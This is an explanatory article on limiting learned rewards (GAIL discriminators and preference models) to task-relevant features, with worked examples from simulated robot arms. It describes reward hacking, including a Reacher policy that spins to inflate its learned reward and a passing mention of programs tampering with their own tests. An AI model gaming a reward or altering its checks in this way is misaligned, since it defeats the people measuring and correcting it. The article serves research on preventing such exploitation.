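# Limiting a learned reward to task-relevant features so that the policy cannot exploit it

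## What does it mean to restrict what a learned reward can see?

Limiting a learned reward to task-relevant features is a technique for training AI systems when nobody has written the goal as a formula. One neural network learns from examples to score behaviour, and a second learns to act in ways that maximize that score. The designer removes information irrelevant to the task from the scoring network's input but leaves the acting network's input unchanged. Researchers developed the technique on simulated robots, and most of the direct evidence about it still comes from those simulations.

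### A robot arm and a block

As an example, a robot arm at a table has to put an orange block on top of a pink one. At each time step, which lasts a fraction of a second, the arm's control program receives an *observation* $o$, consisting of a camera image of the table and readings of the arm's own joint positions and velocities, called *proprioception*. The program returns an *action* $a$, here a velocity for each joint. The *policy* $\pi$ is the mapping from observations to actions, and is a neural network in the work that follows. The *state* $s$ is the whole physical situation, including the exact coordinates of both blocks, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera.

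*Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by trial and error. Each step yields a number, the *reward* $r_t$, and the training algorithm shifts the network's weights so that actions which led to high reward become more probable. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards over time,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

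In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but someone has to design a reward for the robot arm. Giving it 1 point whenever the orange block rests on the pink one is simple, but an untrained arm moving at random will almost never earn the point, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Partial credit for getting close helps, but the arm may learn to keep collecting partial credit without ever stacking the blocks. Other tasks are hard to reduce to a formula at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple hand-made reward tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. These problems make it appealing to learn the reward from data instead.

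### Two kinds of learned reward

The first kind starts from demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the stacking task a few dozen times and records the result. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed how to get a reward out of such recordings, and the method goes by the initials of their title, GAIL. It adds a network called the *discriminator*, $D$, which receives a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1: an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. The two networks have opposite aims,

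$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator (the E stands for expert). The discriminator raises this quantity by scoring demonstrations near 1 and the policy's behaviour near 0. The policy lowers it by behaving in ways that score like demonstrations, and it does so by maximising the reward

$$r(s,a) = -\log(1-D(s,a)).$$

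A pair with $D = 0.1$ gets a reward of about 0.11, one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.69, and one with $D = 0.9$ gets 2.30. (In Ho and Ermon's paper, $D$ is high for the policy, which minimizes $\log D$, but swapping the labels gives the same reward. Their paper also includes an optional bonus for randomness in the policy.) Training cycles through running the policy, updating the discriminator on the new behaviour and the old demonstrations, and updating the policy.

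It helps to know what this reward measures. Write $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ for the discounted frequency with which each state-action pair turns up under the demonstrator and under the policy. For a fixed policy, the discriminator that maximises the objective is $D^* = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, and putting this into the reward gives

$$r = \log\left(1 + \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\right).$$

The policy therefore earns the most reward in situations that the demonstrator visits more often than the policy does. Nothing in the expression refers to stacking, so a difference in elbow angle counts as much as a difference in where the block ends up, provided the discriminator can detect it.

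The second kind of learned reward starts from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward network $\hat r$ so that its total over a clip predicts the choice:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

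Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips and $\succ$ means "preferred to". This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by giving each item a hidden strength $p_i$, setting the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, and then writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the difference is 1, the model predicts that the clip with the higher total will be preferred 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time. Fitting the reward means minimising the cross-entropy between predicted and actual choices, which is ordinary supervised learning. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses this method as one of two ways to fit a reward for a simulated robot arm, but with a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) as the judge instead of a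 person.

As with the discriminator, the fitting procedure does not favour task-relevant features. Using any input that helps predict the human's choices lowers the loss, even if that input only happened to accompany good behaviour in the clips.

### The mask

A *mask* is a function $\phi$ that takes the state and returns the part that the reward network receives. The reward changes from $r(s)$ to $r(\phi(s))$. The policy is still $\pi(a \mid o)$ and receives the whole observation.

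For block stacking, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, let through only the positions of the two blocks relative to the gripper:

$$\phi(s) = (x_{\text{orange}} - x_{\text{gripper}},\; x_{\text{pink}} - x_{\text{gripper}}).$$

Inputs of this sort are called *object-centric features*, and they leave out joint angles and joint velocities. In GAIL the reward becomes $-\log(1-D(\phi(s)))$, and in a preference model each clip's total becomes a sum of $\hat r(\phi(s_t))$. Any two states with the same $\phi(s)$ now earn the same reward. In GAIL, a good imitation now has to match how often each relation between the blocks and gripper occurred in the demonstrations, but the policy can hold its elbow differently from the demonstrator.

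$\phi$ acts on the state, not on the observation. The simulator provides the exact block coordinates, which are needed only during training. The policy never receives them, so it can run on a real arm that has only a camera and joint sensors.

Deleting inputs in this way is called *explicit masking*. *Implicit masking* instead keeps every input and penalizes the reward network during training for responding to the irrelevant ones. It is necessary when the input is a camera image and no list of irrelevant features exists.

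Before GAIL, methods for learning from demonstrations assumed that the reward was a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i f_i(s,a)$ of features $f_i$ that the designer had chosen. Ho and Ermon objected that such methods generally fail to recover the expert's behaviour unless the designer chooses the features very carefully, because the true goal may not be a weighted sum of them. GAIL allowed the reward to be any function of the state and action. With a mask, the designer again chooses the inputs, but the network can combine them in any way.

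### A spurious feature the policy cannot change

A *task-relevant feature* is one that success depends on, such as the height of the orange block above the pink one. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine success. The label is "demonstrator or policy" for a discriminator and "preferred or not" for a preference model. How a spurious feature affects training depends heavily on whether the policy's actions can change it.

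Suppose the discriminator receives camera images, and the lamp over the table was brighter when the demonstrations were recorded than when the policy runs. The discriminator can then use brightness alone to score every demonstration near 1 and everything the policy does near 0. If it does, the arm cannot raise its score, because it cannot change the lamp. With $D \approx 0$ everywhere, the policy earns about $-\log(1-0) = 0$ whether it stacks the block or knocks it off the table. This reward is *uninformative*, meaning that it is about the same for better and worse behaviour.

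In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this failure gets worse as training succeeds. At first the policy performs so badly that the discriminator can use either task-relevant or spurious features to tell it from the demonstrations. As the arm gets better at stacking, its behaviour comes to match the demonstrations in every task-relevant respect, and only the spurious features still separate the two. The reward then stops carrying information about the task, and performance declines. They considered the hardest case to be features the policy cannot control, such as overall brightness and the initial conditions of an episode. They also noted that an image generator, the original use of this kind of adversarial training, produces every pixel its discriminator receives, while a robot arm controls only part of the scene. In their simulations,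 an ordinary GAIL policy could learn to lift a block, but a comparable one failed when two extra blocks were on the table.

Preference models are less affected by this. If the reward is roughly a task term plus a brightness term, the brightness term adds the same amount on average to every policy's reward, so it cannot favour one policy over another. It adds noise, but it does serious harm only when brightness explained the labels so well that the network learned little about the task.

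### A spurious feature the policy can change

Now suppose the spurious feature is the speed of the arm's joints, which the policy controls directly. If the reward network gives that speed even a small positive weight, the policy can earn reward by moving the arm fast, and reinforcement learning searches for ways to earn reward.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe a policy that exploited its learned reward in Reacher, a simulated task in which an arm has to bring its tip to a target. They generated preferences automatically from a known true reward, fitted a reward network to 52,326 comparisons, and trained a policy on it. The network predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy folded its arm and spun. High joint velocity was very weakly correlated with high true reward in the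 training data, and the policy earned a high learned reward by spinning much faster than anything in that data. It scored 45.0 under the learned reward and −42.7 under the true reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4 and −5.6.

This is *exploitation*, in which the policy raises its learned reward without doing the task better. In the joint speed example, the reward steers the policy in the wrong direction. The brightness example is a different failure, because the policy gains nothing and has no direction in which to improve.

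A policy can exploit a discriminator too. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) illustrate this in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* with an image classifier that has to tell cows from camels and often relies on the background, grass or sand. If a camera operator uses the classifier's output to decide where to point the camera, the camera may well end up framing scenery with no animal in it. In GAIL, the policy is like the camera operator and the discriminator is like the classifier. One difference from Reacher is that the discriminator keeps learning, so a trick that works in one round may get less reward in the next, whereas a preference model that nobody updates will keep rewarding spin indefinitely. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons while the policy trained, and they reported that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses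 in the learned reward.

The two failures are not always easy to separate. A policy controls its joint angles, but it may be unable to copy exactly how a human operator moved the arm with a hand-held controller. The discriminator rewards the policy for imitating the operator's mannerisms to the extent that it can, and the mannerisms it can't imitate have the same effect as the lamp.

Exploitation in this sense is one form of *reward hacking*, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) first formally defined as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Reward hacking also covers a program that tampers with its own tests, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists exploitation of a learned reward as a separate mechanism that researchers should not group with the others. *Reward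 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides the field by what the policy exploits, with separate levels for surface features of the output, the evaluator's blind spots, and the surrounding tools and sensors. A mask targets the feature level and would not obviously stop a policy that interferes with the camera.

Even there, one should not expect a guarantee that the policy cannot exploit the reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this essentially never happens unless one of the two rewards is constant. They also found that leaving some terms out of the reward usually does not avoid the problem. Removing inputs is not quite the same as removing terms, but a masked reward is still an imperfect proxy, so the theorem applies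 to it. A mask can still remove the particular ways to exploit the reward that depend on the deleted features.

### Where the idea came from

The mask developed from an earlier method that restricted a policy's inputs. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*, trained simulated snakes, quadrupeds and humanoids with a two-layer controller. The upper layer received all the available information. The lower layer, which drove the joints, received proprioception and a signal from the upper layer, but not the goal's location. They called this *information hiding* and used it to make the lower layer learn general movement skills that a new upper layer could reuse on another task.

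*Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) moved the restriction to the discriminator so that a simulated body could imitate recordings of a body with a different build. Zhu and colleagues applied this approach to manipulation the next year, crediting the locomotion work. They hid the joint readings from the discriminator, the opposite of what Heess and colleagues had done in giving their restricted network those readings and little else.

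None of these papers presents the restriction as a safety measure. Zhu and colleagues list the object-centric discriminator among several techniques to "stabilize and accelerate learning", and say that arm states harmed training by drawing the discriminator towards irrelevant aspects of the movement. Żołna and colleagues likewise wanted an informative reward and better task performance. Tien and colleagues later made the link to reward hacking for preference models, and Ovinnikov and Buhmann made it for discriminators. The early experiments therefore report returns and learning curves, and were not designed to measure exploitation.

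## How does masking stop the policy from exploiting the reward?

A policy can exploit a learned reward only through features that affect the reward, and a mask reduces the number of those features. With a discriminator, masking has a larger effect than it first appears, because the discriminator changes throughout training and the features that drive the reward often change with it.

### Why the discriminator drifts towards spurious features

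The drift is easiest to follow in the discriminator's *logit* $\ell$, the raw number that the network produces before a final function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that $D = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) writes the discriminator in this form and finds the best one by maximising the training objective separately at each input. The best logit is the log of $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, the same ratio that sets the GAIL reward. Suppose the input consists of a task-relevant feature $x$ and a spurious feature $z$, and that the two are independent for both demonstrator and policy. The logit is then a sum:

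$$\ell^*(x,z) = \log\frac{p_E(x)}{p_\pi(x)} + \log\frac{p_E(z)}{p_\pi(z)}.$$

In the drift that Żołna and colleagues described, the second term comes to dominate the first. As the policy gets better at the task, $p_\pi(x)$ approaches $p_E(x)$ and the first term shrinks towards zero, while the second does not change unless the policy also learns to copy $z$.

### A worked example

Let $x=1$ when the block is stacked and $z=1$ when the arm is in the demonstrator's typical pose, such as with the elbow high. The numbers are invented, and $x$ and $z$ are independent throughout.

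| | Demonstrator | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the block is stacked | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability that the arm is in the typical pose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The early policy has the block stacked and the elbow high with probability $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, against 0.9 for the demonstrator. The best discriminator outputs $D = 0.9/(0.9+0.15) = 0.857$, and the reward is $-\log(1-0.857) = 1.95$. The same calculation for the other cases, and for a discriminator that receives only $x$, gives these rewards:

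| Situation | Early, unmasked | Early, masked | Late, unmasked | Late, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked, typical pose | 1.95 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Not stacked, typical pose | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Stacked, other pose | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Not stacked, other pose | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.69 |

Early in training, the unmasked reward favours stacking, but only when the elbow is high. Averaged over the policy's own poses, stacking the block raises the unmasked reward by 0.85 and the masked reward by 1.25. By the late stage, the unmasked reward depends only on the elbow, so it is the same whether the block is stacked or on the floor.

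The gap between 0.85 and 1.25 widens quickly if the pose is hard to reach. Without the mask, the average gain from stacking drops to 0.25 for an early policy that holds the pose 10% of the time, and to 0.03 for one that holds it 1% of the time. As that percentage approaches zero, this becomes the case of the lamp. With the mask, the gain stays at 1.25 however often the policy holds the pose.

Late in training, the masked reward is also flat, at 0.69 for everything, because the policy stacks exactly as often as the demonstrator and there is nothing left to correct. If its success rate slipped to 0.8, the updated masked discriminator would give 0.75 for a stacked block and 0.41 for an unstacked one, and training would push the rate back up. Training also pushes the rate down when the policy succeeds more often than the demonstrator. A policy that stacks 95% of the time gets 0.67 for succeeding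 and 1.10 for failing, because it now fails less often than the demonstrator did. Masking doesn't change this, since the discriminator still rewards imitation. Zhu and colleagues added a hand-written task reward to the imitation reward, and said this was why their final policies achieved higher returns than the human demonstrators.

### Evidence for the drift

In the example, the policy's own success causes the trouble, so one test is to hide the successes from the discriminator and see whether the reward stays useful. Żołna and colleagues did roughly this with *actor early stopping*. They ended a training episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, so that successful behaviour remained rare in the data labelled "policy". In the tables, this corresponds to keeping the discriminator in the early columns while the policy moves on. On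 three simulated tasks (lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another cube), GAIL with early stopping reached human performance. It did better still when they used the true task reward to decide when to stop, as one would expect if successful episodes set off the drift. Early stopping was not enough on harder tasks.

They also simulated the end point of the drift with an "oracle" reward, which gave 1 to every frame from a demonstration and 0 to every frame from the policy, as a discriminator would if it had found a perfect spurious feature. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, policies trained on the oracle never learned to lift the target block. Without those blocks, the policies reached about half the reward of the best method, which is surprising because the oracle gives the same reward to everything the policy does. This is probably because the memory from which the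 policy learned also contained the demonstrations, with their reward of 1, so it could still learn which states were worth reaching.

All of these results come from simulated arms with camera images as the discriminator's input. They support the account of the drift well, but they don't test a coordinate mask like that of Zhu and colleagues.

### When copying the pose does harm

The policy in the example could simply raise its elbow. The second term of the logit would then vanish too, the unmasked reward would settle at 0.69 everywhere, and the policy would stack blocks in the demonstrator's style. If demonstrations are unlimited and the policy's body can do everything the demonstrator's body did, exact imitation is a good target and a mask would at most save time. The unmasked reward causes harm when the policy cannot match the demonstrations exactly.

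This can happen when there are few enough demonstrations for the discriminator to memorise. The demonstrator might place blocks anywhere on the table, but the discriminator sees only a finite set of recorded positions, and a new episode will almost never start from one of them. Żołna and colleagues found discriminators that had memorised the starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. The policy cannot change where its episodes start, however well it performs.

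Noise in the recordings and differences between the person's body and the simulated one have a similar effect. Merel and colleagues had both problems when they trained a simulated humanoid on less than 30 seconds of human walking. In the motion-capture data, bodies sometimes floated or sank into the ground, and the simulated body's mass and joints only loosely resembled the person's. At first, the discriminator received all the policy's inputs, including joint angles and velocities, and the humanoid walked with jerky arms and, to a lesser extent, jerky legs. They then gave the discriminator only the velocity and rotation of the trunk and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. The walking improved dramatically, but they judged this by eye because they had no objective measure, and they had also changed some of the policy's inputs.

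An unreachable pose can lead the policy to give up the task, as well as add noise to training. Suppose the policy's arm is shorter than the demonstrator's and can't reach the blocks with its elbow high, so the policy has to choose between posing and stacking. In the late unmasked column, posing without stacking earns 1.10 and stacking without posing earns 0. Updating the discriminator doesn't fix this. Even when the policy only poses, posing still earns 0.10 and stacking still earns 0, because the demonstrator never stacked a block with a low elbow.

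Real demonstrations are rarely that clean, but a little variety doesn't help much. If the demonstrator had lowered the elbow 1% of the time, the policy would end up stacking about 8% of the time, compared with 90% if the pose were masked. Without the mask, the policy exploits the reward because it gets more reward by doing the task worse. This can happen even when the discriminator is well trained and still learning.

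### What the mask guarantees

The most direct guarantee is invariance, which follows from the definition of the mask: states that differ only in masked features earn the same reward. Summed over a whole run,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(\phi(s_t))\Big] = \sum_u \rho_\pi^\phi(u)\, r(u),$$

where $\rho_\pi^\phi(u)$ is the total discounted frequency of the states for which $\phi(s)=u$. The policy enters the right-hand side only through the distribution of kept features. Two policies with the same distribution therefore earn the same total, whatever weights the reward network has. Elbow angle can still influence future reward, because an arm in an awkward position may fail to reach the block at the next step, but this is the kind of influence the designer wants.

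Explicit masking keeps a feature from affecting the reward whatever weights the network learns. Implicit masking relies on a penalty, so the network may still respond to a feature that predicts the label well enough. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes its own experiments, draws the same distinction for masks on the policy and on its estimate of future reward, noting that a system can't exploit shortcuts it never observes. With a mask on the reward, the policy does observe the shortcut and may even take it, but gets no extra reward for doing so.

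A further guarantee concerns how different the policy and the demonstrator appear to the discriminator. When the discriminator is as good as possible, GAIL's policy minimises the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two distributions of behaviour, as *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) sets out (leaving aside the bonus for randomness). This divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when they don't overlap at all. It belongs to a family called *f-divergences*, each of which averages a convex function $f$ of the ratio between two distributions. For the whole family, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state the *data-processing inequality*, a long-known result according to which transforming the data can only reduce one's ability to tell two distributions apart. A mask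 is such a transformation, so

$$\mathrm{Div}_f\big(\rho_E^\phi, \rho_\pi^\phi\big) \le \mathrm{Div}_f\big(\rho_E, \rho_\pi\big).$$

The proof is short, and it also explains where the masked rewards in the table come from. The ratio that a masked discriminator estimates is an average of the full ratios:

$$\frac{\rho_E^\phi(u)}{\rho_\pi^\phi(u)} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\left[\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)} \,\Big|\, \phi(s)=u\right].$$

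For the early policy with a stacked block, the full ratio is 6 in the typical pose and 0 in any other. The policy spends half its time in the typical pose, so the average is 3 and the masked reward is $\log(1+3) = 1.39$. Since $f$ is convex, Jensen's inequality says that $f$ of an average is at most the average of $f$, and summing over $u$ gives the result. *Spread Divergence* (2018) has a similar proof for the case of dropping some of the variables, which is what Zhu and colleagues do with the joint readings.

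In the worked example, the mask lowers the divergence from 0.36 to 0.21 for the early policy and from 0.22 to 0 for the late policy. Late in training, all of the divergence available to the unmasked discriminator comes from the elbow.

The inequality also implies that a masked discriminator constrains the policy less. A divergence of 0 on $\phi(s)$ permits any behaviour in the masked dimensions. The policy may stack the block correctly while swinging the robot's elbow into a wall, and the discriminator would still score this as a perfect imitation.

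How much information a mask removes depends on how fully the kept features determine the hidden ones. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) analyzes this for a discriminator that receives each state and the next one but not the action between them. The amount lost depends on how much the policy and the demonstrator differ in which actions they use to produce a given change of state. If the dynamics are *injective*, meaning that different actions from the same state always lead to different next states, the two cannot differ in this way, so masking the actions neither reduces the designer's control over them nor adds protection against exploitation.

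### How masked features can still affect the reward

Kept features may encode masked ones, and injective dynamics are the extreme case. Merel and colleagues observed this leak with a simulated two-legged walker, where a discriminator without access to actions trained the policy as well as one with access. They explained that successive states usually reveal the action that connects them. Positions can reveal masked joint angles in the same way. Zhu and colleagues list both absolute and relative object positions among the useful features, and subtracting one from the other gives the gripper's position. For a two-link arm that moves in a plane, that position narrows the joint angles to two configurations, with the elbow bent one way or the other. A six-joint arm can reach the same point in many configurations, so the position reveals its joint angles only partially.

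A partial leak may still be substantial. Suppose that in the worked example the discriminator receives, besides $x$, a kept feature that matches the elbow pose 90% of the time for both demonstrator and policy. In the late stage, adopting the typical pose then raises the reward by 0.68 on average, compared with 1.10 without any mask, so hiding the elbow angle removes less than half of the incentive. The invariance guarantee still holds, because it says only that the policy gains nothing from changes that leave every kept feature the same.

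The reward can also be wrong about the features that masking keeps, particularly in states outside the range of its training data. A network trained only on blocks between 0 and 10 centimetres above the table may return almost any reward for a block at 50 centimetres. Continued updates can correct such errors in a discriminator, and Zhu and colleagues also cap the imitation reward at 10. The cap limits what the policy can earn from a single error, but it is still about 14 times the reward at which policy and demonstrator are indistinguishable, so the policy can still gain a lot by exploiting one.

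The policy can still exploit a masked reward when the kept features are estimated from sensor data. In simulation, a block's position comes directly from the physics engine, so the policy can change it only by moving the block. On a real robot, the position has to be estimated, usually by a network applied to camera images. The reward is then $r(\hat\phi(o))$, where $\hat\phi$ is the estimate, and the guarantee applies to the estimate and not to the block. If the gripper hides the block from the camera, or a shadow makes the estimator place it a few centimetres too high, the policy can earn reward for a stack that doesn't exist. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by doing all their reward-based training in simulation and then moving the finished policy to a real arm, so their experiments don't test how well a mask works with estimated positions.

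### A causal account of the drift

The two-feature example assumed that $z$ separates demonstrator from policy. Ovinnikov and Buhmann use a causal analysis to explain how such a feature gets into the data. They divide the discriminator's input into causal features $x^{(c)}$ and non-causal, or spurious, features $x^{(nc)}$. The discriminator estimates a ratio of densities over both sets jointly. If that ratio is easier to estimate from $x^{(nc)}$, the reward depends on $x^{(nc)}$ and the policy is optimized for those features. The states that the policy visits become its half of the discriminator's training data in the next round, so the policy's response to one spurious reward affects the next.

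A causal graph of a single time step explains where the correlations come from. It contains the state, the action, the next state, a label $O$ for whether the step was expert-level, and a *setting* $E$, which records the source of the data, such as which demonstrator produced it. Ideally, $E$ should give no information about $O$ once the discriminator has the relevant features. But the graph contains *colliders*, variables with two causes, and knowing the value of a collider makes its causes informative about each other. Suppose the gripper ended up further to the right than usual, either because the arm received a large command or because the joints were loose. If we then learn that the joints were tight, we can conclude that the command was large. Conditioning on a collider in this way creates a statistical path between $E$ and $O$, although neither causes the other.

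In one of the cases they describe, masking an input can create a spurious correlation. If the discriminator receives the next state but not the action, the next state is a collider with a hidden cause, and a path opens between the setting and the label. Merel and colleagues saw no harm from leaving out actions, but the demonstrations in that comparison came from a single trained policy with the same body, so the setting hardly varied. The problem seems more serious when demonstrations are pooled from several robots.

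*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) extends the analysis to demonstrations pooled from different experts. Each expert has personal preferences as well as the shared goal, and when all the demonstrations carry the same "expert" label, the preferences of whoever contributed the most data look like part of the task. In the paper's small grid example, every expert walks from one corner to the opposite one, but most take the same route. A standard method learned a reward that overfitted to the recorded routes and partly failed to produce a sensible policy.

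### The invariance penalty

Ovinnikov and Buhmann's remedy is a form of implicit masking. They add a term to the discriminator's loss, borrowed from a method called *invariant risk minimisation*:

$$\sum_e \Big[\mathcal{L}^e(\ell) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,\mathcal{L}^e(w\cdot\ell)\big\|^2_{w=1}\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the ordinary classification loss on data from setting $e$, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If raising or lowering $w$ would reduce the loss in some setting, the discriminator is relying on its features too little or too much there, respectively, and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero only when the same discriminator is correctly scaled in every setting.

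Suppose a feature agrees with the label 95% of the time in one setting and 80% in another. A discriminator fitted to equal amounts of data from both settings treats the feature as 87.5% reliable, which is too low for the first setting and too high for the second. Using the feature lowers the two classification losses by a total of 0.63, but at $\lambda = 50$, the strength used in the robot experiments, it adds a penalty of 2.13. The discriminator therefore does better by almost ignoring the feature. A feature with 80% agreement in both settings incurs no penalty.

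The invariance penalty works only on spurious features that predict the label better in some settings than in others. If the lamp was always brighter during the demonstrations than during the policy's runs, brightness predicts the label equally well in every setting and the penalty does not remove it. An explicit mask would. Żołna and colleagues similarly argue that generic regularisation cannot stop a discriminator from using features that differ systematically between demonstrator and policy, and that the data do not identify which features are spurious without further assumptions. A mask supplies such an assumption by hand, while the invariance penalty assumes that whatever stays stable across settings belongs to the task.

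The experimental support is mixed. Ovinnikov and Buhmann first tested the penalty on a point moving to a target in two dimensions, using ten demonstrations that passed through different intermediate goals. They tried four penalty strengths, two imitation methods and four numbers of discriminator updates per round. They reported a consistent positive effect, but their results table is less clear. The best of the four strengths beats the unpenalised version in seven of eight cases, but this comparison gives the penalty four chances to beat a single unpenalised result. When each strength is compared separately, the penalised policy did better in 16 of 32 cases, no more than expected by chance.

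The results on simulated walking robots are stronger. For a four-legged robot trained with GAIL and an algorithm that reuses old data, masking raised the true return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the demonstrations' 4,304, although the scores varied widely (standard deviations of 1,835 and 1,243). With another training algorithm, a simpler smoothness penalty clearly outperformed masking on one of the four robots, with a return of 4,118 against 2,788.

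The 2024 follow-up is closer to a test of exploitation. Ovinnikov and colleagues froze the learned reward, so further discriminator training could not correct it, and trained new policies on it from scratch in simulations with altered body mass, joint range, motor range or friction. The penalty improved the true return across a wide range of body-mass changes for three of five robots and did not reduce it for the other two. However, they chose the penalty strength separately for each robot, so these results overstate the method's benefit.

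*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same division into causal and non-causal features to reward models for language models, where response length is a typical non-causal feature. For robots, the claim that policies exploit spurious correlations in the reward remains mostly theoretical. The experiments measure how well policies perform but do not check whether the weaker ones earned reward through non-causal features. Ovinnikov and Buhmann themselves wrote in 2023 that the link to reward hacking still needed to be established.

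## Why does the policy keep the full observation?

The policy needs more information than the reward network because it has to bring about a good situation, while the reward network only has to score it. Whether the orange block rests on the pink one depends only on where the two blocks are, but the joint velocities that will put it there also depend on how the arm is bent and how fast it is already moving. A policy that lacks an input it needs may be unable to do the task even when the scores are right. Masking the policy would also add little protection against exploitation, because features that the reward network doesn't receive already have no direct effect on the reward.

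### The same goal can require different commands

Consider an arm that moves in a plane and has two links, each 1 metre long. Its tip is 1 metre to the right of the shoulder and 1 metre above it. The arm can reach this point in two poses, and a reward that depends only on the vector from the tip to a target is the same in both. Now suppose the target lies to the right. The tip's velocity is

$$\dot{x} = J(q)\,\dot{q},$$

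where $q$ holds the joint angles and $J$, the *Jacobian*, is a matrix that changes with them. Solving for a tip speed of 1 metre per second to the right gives a different command for each pose (in radians per second, with anticlockwise positive):

| Pose | Shoulder | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Upper arm horizontal, forearm vertical | 0 | −1 |
| Upper arm vertical, forearm horizontal | −1 | +1 |

If the policy sent the first command in the second pose, the tip would move straight down. A policy that received only the tip-to-target vector could not distinguish the poses. If the poses were equally common, the command with the smallest average squared error would be the mean of the two commands, which moves the tip diagonally downwards in either pose.

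The general reason is visible in the equation for $Q(s,a)$, the highest expected total reward the policy can earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(\phi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The mask removes features from the first term. The second term still depends on the whole state because $P$, the probability of each next state, depends on it. Masking the policy's input too would be harmless if $\phi(s)$ and the action were enough to predict $\phi(s')$, but for the arm they are not.

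In *Imitation Learning from Video by Leveraging Proprioception*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) measured what a policy gains from its joint readings. Their discriminator received four consecutive video frames, and their policy received only joint readings. They compared this policy with three methods whose policies acted from video, on six simulated tasks such as balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged body walk. Over ten runs per task, the policy with joint readings did better in almost all cases. However, the joint readings replaced the images, and a network can learn more easily from a few numbers than from thousands of pixels, so some of the gain may come from the simpler input rather than from extra information.

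### An arm that imitates a different arm

Merel and colleagues gave the policy and the discriminator different inputs to test whether one arm could imitate another with a different build. The demonstrator was a simulated two-link arm trained by reinforcement learning to reach a target that moved every second. They recorded 100 four-second episodes. The imitating policy received the sine and cosine of each joint angle, the joint velocities, and the vector from the arm's tip to the target. The discriminator received only that vector.

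When the imitator was also a two-link arm, it learned about equally well whether the discriminator received the full observation or only the tip-to-target vector. This fits the earlier point that a mask matters little when the policy can copy the demonstrator exactly. A three-link arm also learned the task from the two-link demonstrations with the masked discriminator. There was no unmasked comparison, and there probably couldn't have been, because the demonstrations contain six joint readings per step and the three-link arm produces nine, so they don't fit the same network. The masked discriminator avoids this problem because the tip-to-target vector has the same meaning for both arms.

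The three-link policy still needs its joint readings. Because the target moves, the vector doesn't determine where the tip is, and even with a known tip position, a three-link arm can be bent in many ways. Merel and colleagues showed that the two networks can work with different inputs, but they did not train a policy on the vector alone, so their results don't show how much worse a masked policy would have performed.

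The jerky walking in their humanoid experiment improved once the discriminator no longer received joint readings, but this is weaker evidence for the mask. The body had 56 motor-driven joint angles, and they suspected that errors accumulate along the chain of joints from the torso to the hand. A 3-degree error at the shoulder shifts a hand that is 60 centimetres away by about 3 centimetres, while the same error at the wrist hardly matters. Comparing joint angles doesn't directly account for this difference.

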